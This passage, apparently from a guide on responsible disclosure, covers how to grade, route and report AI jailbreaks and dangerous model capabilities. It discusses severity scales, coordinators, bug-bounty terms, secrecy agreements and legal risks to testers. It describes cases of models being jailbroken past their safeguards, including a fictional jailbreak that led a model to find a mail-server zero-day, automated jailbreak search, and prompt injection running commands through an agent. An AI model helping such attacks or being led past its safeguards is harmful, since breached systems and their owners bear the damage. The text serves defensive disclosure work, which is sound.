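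The schemes also differ in scope. If the same technique made Larch Code give instructions for a biological weapon, its universality would rise on the CNAS axes but its CJS breadth would not change, because CJS breadth counts only offensive cyber tasks.

Both schemes would mark this finding down because it is secret, which is fair only while it stays secret. If the finder's notes leak, discoverability goes from zero to the full score overnight, and a repair that takes weeks will come too late. Someone else may also find the technique independently, which has become easier. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that refines an attack using only the target's responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS.

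Giving a technique a lower grade because its reporter kept it private also creates a bad incentive. If payment or repair speed depended on the CJS level, a finder could get more money or a faster repair by publishing. A sensible precaution is to grade the jailbreak twice. Grading it as things stand helps determine whether to act immediately, while grading it as if it were already public gives a better basis for a repair deadline.

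Neither scheme has an axis for whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, and the lack of that information caused so much trouble with CVSS. Anthropic does mention active use when describing its response. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming such a case.

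### The industry version

Anthropic still called the CJS scale an early draft in late November 2026. By then the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles the CJS scale. Tom's Hardware noted the similarity in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the framework.

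The Forum scores each finding from 0 to 3 on four axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure severity and the others likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. For the Larch Code jailbreak, this should keep low scores on the other axes from hiding the dangerous part of the finding, without anyone having to use discretion.

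Some definitions differ from Anthropic's too. A full score for gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards, which usually only the developer can test. A zero for discovery means the technique takes a lot of paid computing, privileged access or special infrastructure to find. As Tom's Hardware describes it, this score depends on how hard the technique is to find, not on whether the reporter has kept it secret, which removes most of the incentive to publish.

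The baseline for gain still shifts with what attackers can get elsewhere. Jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic scores zero for gain if an attacker can buy an equally good service on the black market. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on the framework's ratings, so a finder who receives one should ask the developer which version of the framework it used and how it scored each axis.

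### Findings that involve no jailbreak

Sometimes there is no technique to grade. If the finding is a hole in a sandbox, CVSS is enough. If a model has already broken into something, the consequences matter most. Kumari reports that Microsoft judges severity by results such as unauthorised access or automated actions, not just by the jailbreak technique. Where the model is deployed matters for the same reason. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a different kind of event in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can operate a company's live systems.

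If a model does something dangerous without a jailbreak, the finder should check whether the developer meant to allow it. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists uses that its classifiers should block, including ransomware, the automatic generation of exploits and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic generally allows debugging and the repair of known flaws. If the model writes ransomware on a plain request, the safeguard has failed as badly as if a working jailbreak were public.

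The hardest finding to grade is a capability that a tester demonstrates with the safeguards off. The nearest thing to a scale for this case is the thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical cyber threshold is the ability to automate a multi-stage intrusion, to discover zero-days, or to let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The frameworks describe how each company tests for severe risks and addresses them through stronger security for the weights, safeguards on the released model, and accountability measures.

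The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to the severity of a model's capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. The "Critical" level includes a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development.

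Developers usually test against these thresholds before release, but an outsider's finding may show that the tests missed something. The grader should therefore ask whether the finding shows that the model has crossed a threshold the developer said it had not reached. If so, the developer needs to apply all the measures required at that level, and adjusting one classifier isn't enough. If the developer had already acknowledged the capability, the finding changes much less, and the urgent task is to check whether the existing safeguards work.

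Like the jailbreak scales, these thresholds have a problem with moving baselines. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that what counts as an advanced capability today may later become ordinary defensive practice. The Forum's earlier *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. The choice matters because if a company compares each new model with the previous one, a series of modest improvements may never cross a threshold for added risk, even if the last model is far more dangerous than the first.

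Companies also write these thresholds themselves, and the wording increasingly has legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to establish what they commit each company to do, and notes that new legislation builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. A finder who believes a model has crossed a threshold should therefore quote the developer's exact wording in the report and match the evidence to each clause.

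## Deciding who should receive the report

A finding has to reach someone who can act on it, and with AI systems that often means telling more than one party. The developer can change a hosted model but doesn't control the mail server that the model can break into. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) quotes a CERT/CC guide that describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

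The table gives a suggested order for contacting the recipients when the finder works for none of them. This order assumes a hosted model. Once the weights are public, the other recipients matter more.

| Recipient | Flaw in the surrounding software | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | First, if it made the software | First | First | First, along with the owner of the breached system |
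| A company with a product built on the model | First, if it made the faulty part | After the developer, if it can add a check of its own | Only if its product gives the model risky access | At once, if the model was running in its product |
| The maker of flawed software | First, if it made the sandbox or tool | Only if the jailbroken model found a new flaw | At once, for each new flaw the model found | At once, if the model used an unknown flaw |
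| The owner of a breached system | Nobody to tell | Nobody to tell | Nobody to tell | First, along with the developer |
| Other developers | If they use the same component | If it works on their models | If their models are about as capable | Once the breach is over, if their models could do the same |
| A coordinator | If several makers share the flaw, or the maker doesn't answer | If it works on several companies' models, or the developer doesn't answer | For the software flaws only | If other systems have the same hole |
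| Government | Rarely, beyond the coordinator | If the grade is high and the developer doesn't act | If defenders outside the company need time to prepare | If the breach affects essential services or looks like a crime |

The fictional Larch Code jailbreak, which led to a zero-day in a popular mail server, concerns both the mail server's maker and the assistant's developer, so the finder should write a separate report for each. The maker should get the flaw and the exploit but not the jailbreak. The finder should also tell the maker that a model found the flaw and how much effort that took, because anyone with a similar model might find it soon. The developer should get the jailbreak and a description of the result, and can ask for the exploit later if needed. If one report leaks, it will expose either the jailbreak or the exploit, but not both.

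Each report can carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that security teams use for sensitive information. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), red limits the report to named recipients, amber to an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, and green to a trusted community, while clear lets anyone see it. The labels have no legal force and depend on everyone's cooperation.

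### What each recipient can do

The developer of a hosted model can reproduce the finding with the safeguards off, search its records for other people using the same technique, and change the model for every user. But it can't patch other companies' software, and it has a commercial reason to call the finding minor.

A company that builds a product on the model can narrow the model's permissions, rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model, often within hours. It has no access to the weights and usually no access to the developer's classifiers. Its support staff may dismiss the report as the developer's problem, or forward a working jailbreak to colleagues who don't need it.

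Only the maker of flawed software can issue the official patch, but it may not have the staff to do so quickly. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), many volunteers who maintain open-source programs struggle to keep up with fixes. Sending them fifty unchecked results from a model makes this worse.

The owner of a breached system can shut the intruder out, change passwords and preserve its own logs. The owner can't see what the model did before reaching the system, so the first message should include times, network addresses and any accounts the model used. Because an unexpected email about a break-in looks a lot like extortion, the finder should use the owner's published security contact, ask for nothing in return and give a phone number.

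Other developers who receive the report can test their own models and adjust their classifiers before anyone attacks them. But they compete with the first developer and may exploit the news. According to Hackaday, a few companies got early notice of Heartbleed in 2014 and then advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributors were caught unprepared.

A coordinator can reach software makers the finder has never heard of and get them to agree on a disclosure date. It can't compel anyone to write a patch, and it can't run a hosted model with the safeguards turned off. The coordinator's records of unpatched flaws are also an attractive target for hackers.

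Governments can warn the operators of power grids and banks, and they know things about attackers that companies don't. They can sometimes restrict a model's distribution, but they can't repair the model. They may also overreact, leak the report or keep the finding for their own use.

### A reporting system for capabilities

None of these recipients has the job of collecting reports about dangerous capabilities and preparing the rest of society for them. O'Brien and his co-authors, drawing on interviews with 66 experts, designed a system for this in June 2024. They called it Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, "dual-use" because the same ability can serve attack or defence. It works in five steps:

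1. A finder identifies the capability. This may be the developer's own staff, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a central coordinator, ideally inside the US government. A developer that makes the discovery itself reports straight to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports by type and urgency and passes the important ones to the agency that leads on that risk. For cyberattacks this would be CISA, and for nuclear weapons probably the Department of Energy. If a capability fits no agency, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other machines, the coordinator handles it until it finds a suitable owner.
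4. The lead agency brings together a working group from government, companies and civil society, which verifies the threat and plans a response. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more go up to the President and the National Security Council.
5. The defenders act. The developer strengthens its security and safeguards, while others protect whatever the capability endangers. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, would be among the defenders against biological weapons.

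O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure jumps partway through training. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and federal agencies then use the model to find flaws for operators to patch. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model but achieves little with it.

The main difference from software disclosure is that secrecy gives everyone else time to prepare for a capability that remains, whereas a software embargo gives the maker time to remove the flaw. That time runs out when attackers learn of the capability and get a model that has it, whether by stealing the weights, downloading an open-weight model or training their own, so nobody can agree on the date in advance. The example is optimistic in giving defenders a full year and in assuming that operators of old industrial equipment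 would install the patches.

The proposed office would be small, with 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. The paper suggests placing it in CISA, the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Department of Energy, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Wherever it is placed, the office would have to overcome the good reasons people have for not reporting. Companies fear that the government will leak their trade secrets. A researcher who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might break the law by receiving it. Checking whether a capability is real can also be a crime if it involves making an illegal substance.

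Congress has not created this coordinator. The proposal would have strengthened a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The law firm Lewis Brisbois notes that the Trump administration revoked that order on its first day. Part of the worked example has happened without a coordinator. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that some companies have delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch flaws first. The company that owns the model therefore mostly decides whether defenders get this head start.

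### Proposals and agreements since then

CNAS's June 2026 proposal covers only jailbreaks. The think tank wants a standing process run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems. The agencies would receive each new jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. They would then share the results across government and authorise publication in a way that limits the danger. They would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

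The testing would be very useful because few outside finders have the resources to try a jailbreak on every leading model. Authorising publication is more difficult because CNAS does not explain what would happen if an independent researcher published without permission. The agencies' capacity is also in doubt. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Gizmodo reports that a government directive restricted CAISI's work the following month.

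Developers in the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information with each other about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include offensive cyber skills. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or improve their safeguards. The agreement also includes legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, two concerns that had discouraged companies from sharing test results.

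The Forum describes the first year as promising and credits the agreement with concrete security improvements, but gives no figures. An outside finder can't rely on this channel. A report enters it only if a member passes it on, and developers outside the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese companies, don't receive it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed a jailbreak clearinghouse that outsiders could use.

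The same document, published in May 2026, separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Usually a company tells an authority | Depends on the case |
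| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |

A report that a model can find zero-days is information sharing, because nothing has happened yet. A break-in calls for all three. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, so a finder who notifies an authority hasn't necessarily reached anyone who can stop the harm.

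It also argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it to regulators, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but the members also benefit from not having such a duty. Without one, six companies could all know about a dangerous capability while the government and the people it endangers did not.

### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It provides for two separate schemes.

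The first is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury was to set it up with the NSA, CISA and others, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. It is meant to stop people from scanning the same software twice, check the flaws they find, and decide which patches come first. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and declined to say which companies were taking part.

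When Gold Eagle launched, it received reports through VINCE, which VINCE-NT has since replaced. According to Executive Gov, Gold Eagle is a first stage that checks reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that qualify then become VINCE cases.

A finder could therefore report the mail-server flaw to Gold Eagle, but the programme isn't designed for reports that a model can find such flaws. Even for software flaws, it is seldom the best place to report first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that he doesn't expect anyone to go there first, though it may help with flaws that need national coordination. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure expert, said CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could be delayed for weeks or months.

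Companies also don't know what protects them if they hand over flaws that have no fix, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The core protections come from a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and K&L Gates (2026) warned in July that they were authorised only until 30 September 2026. A company should check whether these protections still apply before relying on them.

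Under the order's second scheme, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order's section on this scheme cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

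The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. Gold notes that the White House has limited releases by other means, including export controls on Anthropic and a request to OpenAI to restrict its latest model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The government finished the framework in August, but Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner. An outside finder who suspects that a model has crossed the threshold therefore has no way to check and no published way to report the suspicion.

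A later agreement could give finders another contact. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have an internal team that checks its safety controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The accord imposes no legal requirements and isn't a reporting scheme for outsiders, but a finder whose report has stalled with a product team could reasonably copy it to the auditor or the board committee, whose job is to see that the company fixes problems.

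### The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute is a good choice for a second opinion because it has the skills to reproduce a difficult finding. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 records that the institute jailbroke the model within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent tasks. The institute also tests models before release in partnership with developers, so it knows whom to contact. However, it is not a regulator and can't order a company to change anything. Another complication is that the US framework is secret, and Conner lists as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

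The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Office is therefore a sensible recipient if a developer ignores a grave finding, but a slow one for a jailbreak that must be blocked immediately. Under the Act, companies that build on a model can complain to the Office about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Office a formal alert about a risk. An independent finder has neither power, and may do best to persuade such a company or the panel to take up the case.

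### The developer first, or several parties at once

The need for secrecy is the best argument for telling only the developer at first. In October 2026, news of php2shell, a serious flaw in the PHP programming language, leaked a day early. Hackaday reports that, according to the security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attacks began before most administrators knew there was anything to fix. The same week, somebody sent a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. With AI tools, attackers can now turn published details into a working exploit within hours. A leaked jailbreak may not need that work, since it can be text that anyone can paste.

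Software makers often have to accept this risk because many organisations must prepare their patches together. But only one party can fix a jailbreak that works on a single hosted model, so telling others gains little at first.

The argument is weaker when the developer has reasons to disagree about the danger. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a dispute between a company and an evaluator it has hired. In the public disagreement over Fable 5, Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak backed only by "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". If a neutral tester had held written evidence, both sides could have checked it. Telling the government directly, without such a tester, also had a major downside, because the dispute ended with Anthropic cutting off all public access to the model.

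Reporting to the developer first offers even less protection when the developer is the finder, as is often the case with capabilities. The report then stays inside the company unless the company chooses to share it or the law requires it to.

Governments have a conflict of interest too, because a flaw that threatens their own systems may also let them break into someone else's. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Its exploit leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used it to disable hospitals and businesses around the world. The NSA would have a central role in CNAS's process and already has one under Executive Order 14409. Anyone who reports a zero-day to a government should therefore tell the software's maker at the same time, since a patch will end the flaw's value as a weapon.

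Patching a flaw does not remove a model's ability to find new ones, so the model stays valuable after each patch. Governments may also compete with defenders for access to it. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations its cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview. One of its concerns was whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

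For most jailbreaks, the finder should tell the developer first and set a deadline, perhaps a week away, for a named person to reply. If nobody replies, or the developer dismisses the evidence without testing it, the finder should go to a coordinator or a government tester. The finder should explain this plan in the first message, which makes the report harder to ignore. A week is too long to wait if a model is already inside someone's system or has found flaws that other companies need to patch. For a capability that puts essential services at risk, the finder should give the developer a day or two to confirm the result and then ask which defenders it has told. If it has told none, the finder should contact CISA or its national equivalent and describe what the model can do, but not how to make the model do it.

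## Bug bounties, secrecy agreements and legal protection for reporters

Most developers have several channels for reports, each with its own terms. The channel affects whether the finder is paid, who else may hear about the finding, and whether the developer has promised not to sue. Many AI companies have no suitable channel.

### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from the market research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's policy in the standard file where websites list a security contact, on the large bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 documents and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

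The study found no channel for reporting flaws of any kind at 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. In their policies, 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI security. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI security and only 8% had no reporting channel.

The policies that do mention AI mostly welcome flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws:

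| Kind of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small. The paper's 27% for jailbreaks is 3 of 11 policies. None of its categories corresponds to a dangerous capability. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, patched a flaw that let planted text run commands through its agent, even though its policy didn't cover AI flaws.

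The most common reasons for excluding a type of flaw were that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is reasonable when a jailbreak produces rude replies, but a working exploit written by the model can harm people outside the session.

### What five developers offer

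The table compares the main programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Who can report | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Publication once OpenAI agrees |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of company information; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Anyone | No secrecy agreement announced |
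| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks | Varies | Anyone not under US sanctions | Publication after written confirmation |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Approved applicants | Secrecy agreement, even after a repair |
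| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Nothing | Anyone | Publication once both sides agree on timing |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI bounties | Security flaws; no jailbreaks | Nothing for jailbreaks | For jailbreaks, Google has feedback buttons and SpaceXAI an email address | Nothing to sign for a jailbreak, and no promises in return |

OpenAI's highest rewards are for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product normally earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, with larger sums for exceptional cases. The safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Arghire, a SecurityWeek correspondent. OpenAI says people who report flaws can also ask for credit in its published advisories, under their own name or an alias.

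The Bio Bounty began as a temporary contest on GPT-5.5. Entrants had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI made the bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

None of these programmes clearly covers a jailbreak that gets an OpenAI model to break into computers. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The finder should describe the harm and suggest a remedy, because a report titled "jailbreak" risks automatic rejection.

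Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, which let them flag an individual answer but gave them nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. They got no acknowledgement. An outsider with a serious jailbreak of a Google or Meta model probably has to find a personal contact or go through a coordinator.

### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic has a closed, paid programme for biological jailbreaks and an open, unpaid one for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the closed programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) mentions only biological threats. Someone with a chemical-weapons jailbreak should therefore ask whether it qualifies before applying.

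Approved testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers, and a set of harmful biology questions to try to make it answer. Anthropic pays for new universal jailbreaks on a sliding scale, based on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. In return, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal almost anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

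The cyber programme places far fewer restrictions on finders. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic opened the programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5. The announcement names only that model, so anyone who jailbreaks a later one should ask whether the same terms apply.

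Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. The timing supports them, but there is also a practical reason to treat biology differently. A software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model found, whereas instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous after the jailbreak stops working. This justifies keeping the questions and answers secret, but it is a weak reason to hide that somebody found a jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it.

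They also write that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely. This is a little too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* includes a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats and whose security bounty rules give an email address for jailbreaks. Neither route offers payment, and it is unclear whether the security bounty's legal promises cover jailbreaks.

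Changes since August 2026 have mainly helped people who look for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's November increase applied to its security bounty. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to models with fewer safeguards. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply for the "Defense" tier, but only organisations can apply for the tier that adds authorised penetration testing. Anthropic permits independent bounty research and coordinated disclosure, though it normally requires members to let it keep their data. Approved researchers may therefore be able to look for software flaws without first jailbreaking the model. Neither change introduced payment for cyber jailbreaks or relaxed the secrecy rules for biological ones.

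### The case against broad secrecy agreements

Unlike an embargo, these NDAs can last indefinitely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applied its NDA to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such terms protect the developer's reputation more than the public. The terms keep governments from learning how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. They may also bar a finder from warning a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak, so anyone who expects such overlap should get written permission to share the finding before signing.

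They also argue that strict terms drive skilled people away, and that some finders will post jailbreaks publicly or sell them instead of reporting them. There is little direct evidence that testers are staying away. It consists mainly of critical comments on the forum Hacker News, where one person with relevant interests called the NDA "a lot to ask".

Developers may also keep quiet because of liability. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This gives a company a motive to leave reports unanswered, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not show that any company has done so for this reason.

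They ask developers for four changes:

1. Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the rubric for high-severity jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and these decisions would appear in published statistics.
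3. Keep reporting programmes open all year, for cyberattacks as well as biological and other weapons.
4. Share jailbreak data and remedies with other developers regularly.

Developers have made some progress. The Bio Bounty now runs continuously, and Anthropic has published its CJS scale for cyber jailbreaks but still keeps the rubric for its biological programme internal.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and grade every report against a common rubric. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the developers contribute, and release statistics on how long it took to fix each model.

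With a clearinghouse, finders would not have to negotiate with each company, and the company with the most to lose would no longer do the grading. But the clearinghouse would depend on money from the companies it grades, and telling governments at the outset is hard to justify for a minor jailbreak of one hosted model. Narrower NDAs look like the better first step because each developer can adopt them without waiting for a new institution.

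### Why developers restrict reports

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that releasing a jailbreak before a repair could cause serious harm.

Developers also say that model problems don't suit bounties. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, describes them as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. A bounty normally pays for a discrete flaw, so a developer that offered one for jailbreaks could end up paying for many variations on the same trick. However, this is mainly an argument against paying for reports. A developer that can't fix a jailbreak quickly still needs to know about it, if only to watch for people using it.

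The volume of reports is another problem, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something it shouldn't, and AI can write up each case. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working proof of concept and lets staff close false or theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. An open channel for jailbreaks could use similar filters and require a minimum success rate over a stated number of runs. A closed programme also reduces the volume, but it may reject an outsider with an important finding.

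### What a tester risks legally

Testing a model for harmful behaviour often breaks the developer's usage policy, even if the tester means well. The developer may close the tester's account or, less likely, sue for breach of contract. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". If read broadly, these bans could cover much of what a careful tester does, such as using a script to run the same prompt 50 times.

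Reporters also face risks under computer-misuse law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and victims can sue. It is uncertain how far this applies to someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account, but the risk is much clearer if the model's commands reach another person's machine. In the sample report on the fictional Larch Code, the finder owned the second machine. If it had belonged to a stranger, the police might have questioned the finder about why a program under their control had opened its files.

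The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy may not protect someone testing a model for dangerous answers. HackerOne has asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI research and supports a similar exemption from copyright restrictions.

A safe harbour protects testers from legal action by the developer. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others, but the wording varies. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its security policy. The tester must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, and must not keep other people's data or make payment a condition of disclosure. Anthropic alone decides whether the tester acted in good faith, and the clause doesn't promise to keep the tester's account open. OpenAI's security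 bounty has paid nothing for problems with models, but OpenAI explicitly extended its safe harbour to research on them. A safe harbour for "vulnerabilities" may not cover jailbreaks, so testers should check for explicit wording like OpenAI's.

A developer's safe harbour doesn't bind anyone else, including prosecutors, cloud companies, other AI developers and the owners of websites the model visits. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, must comply with the terms of any third party involved. Anthropic lets finders report similar flaws to other organisations, but it can't authorise them to test those organisations' systems.

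In its security policy, Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party about a flaw until they have its written confirmation. A finder who turns to a coordinator after a week without a reply could therefore lose the safe harbour. In the first message, the finder should ask for permission to bring in a named coordinator if nobody replies by a certain date. The finder should present that date as a plan and keep it separate from any mention of money, because Anthropic withholds protection from anyone who makes threats. The finder should also save a dated copy of the policy, because Anthropic applies the version in force when it received the report.

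### When to publish

Embargoes for ordinary software are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give those organisations 30 days to fix high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, down from 90 days for all flaws. The limit remains seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Anthropic reasons that models now help to write patches, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

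The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models, since attackers can automate the search for those too. Yet Anthropic's security policy sets no deadline for letting a finder publish. OpenAI's original bounty rules were a little more specific. Under them, OpenAI would typically authorise disclosure within 90 days, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*.

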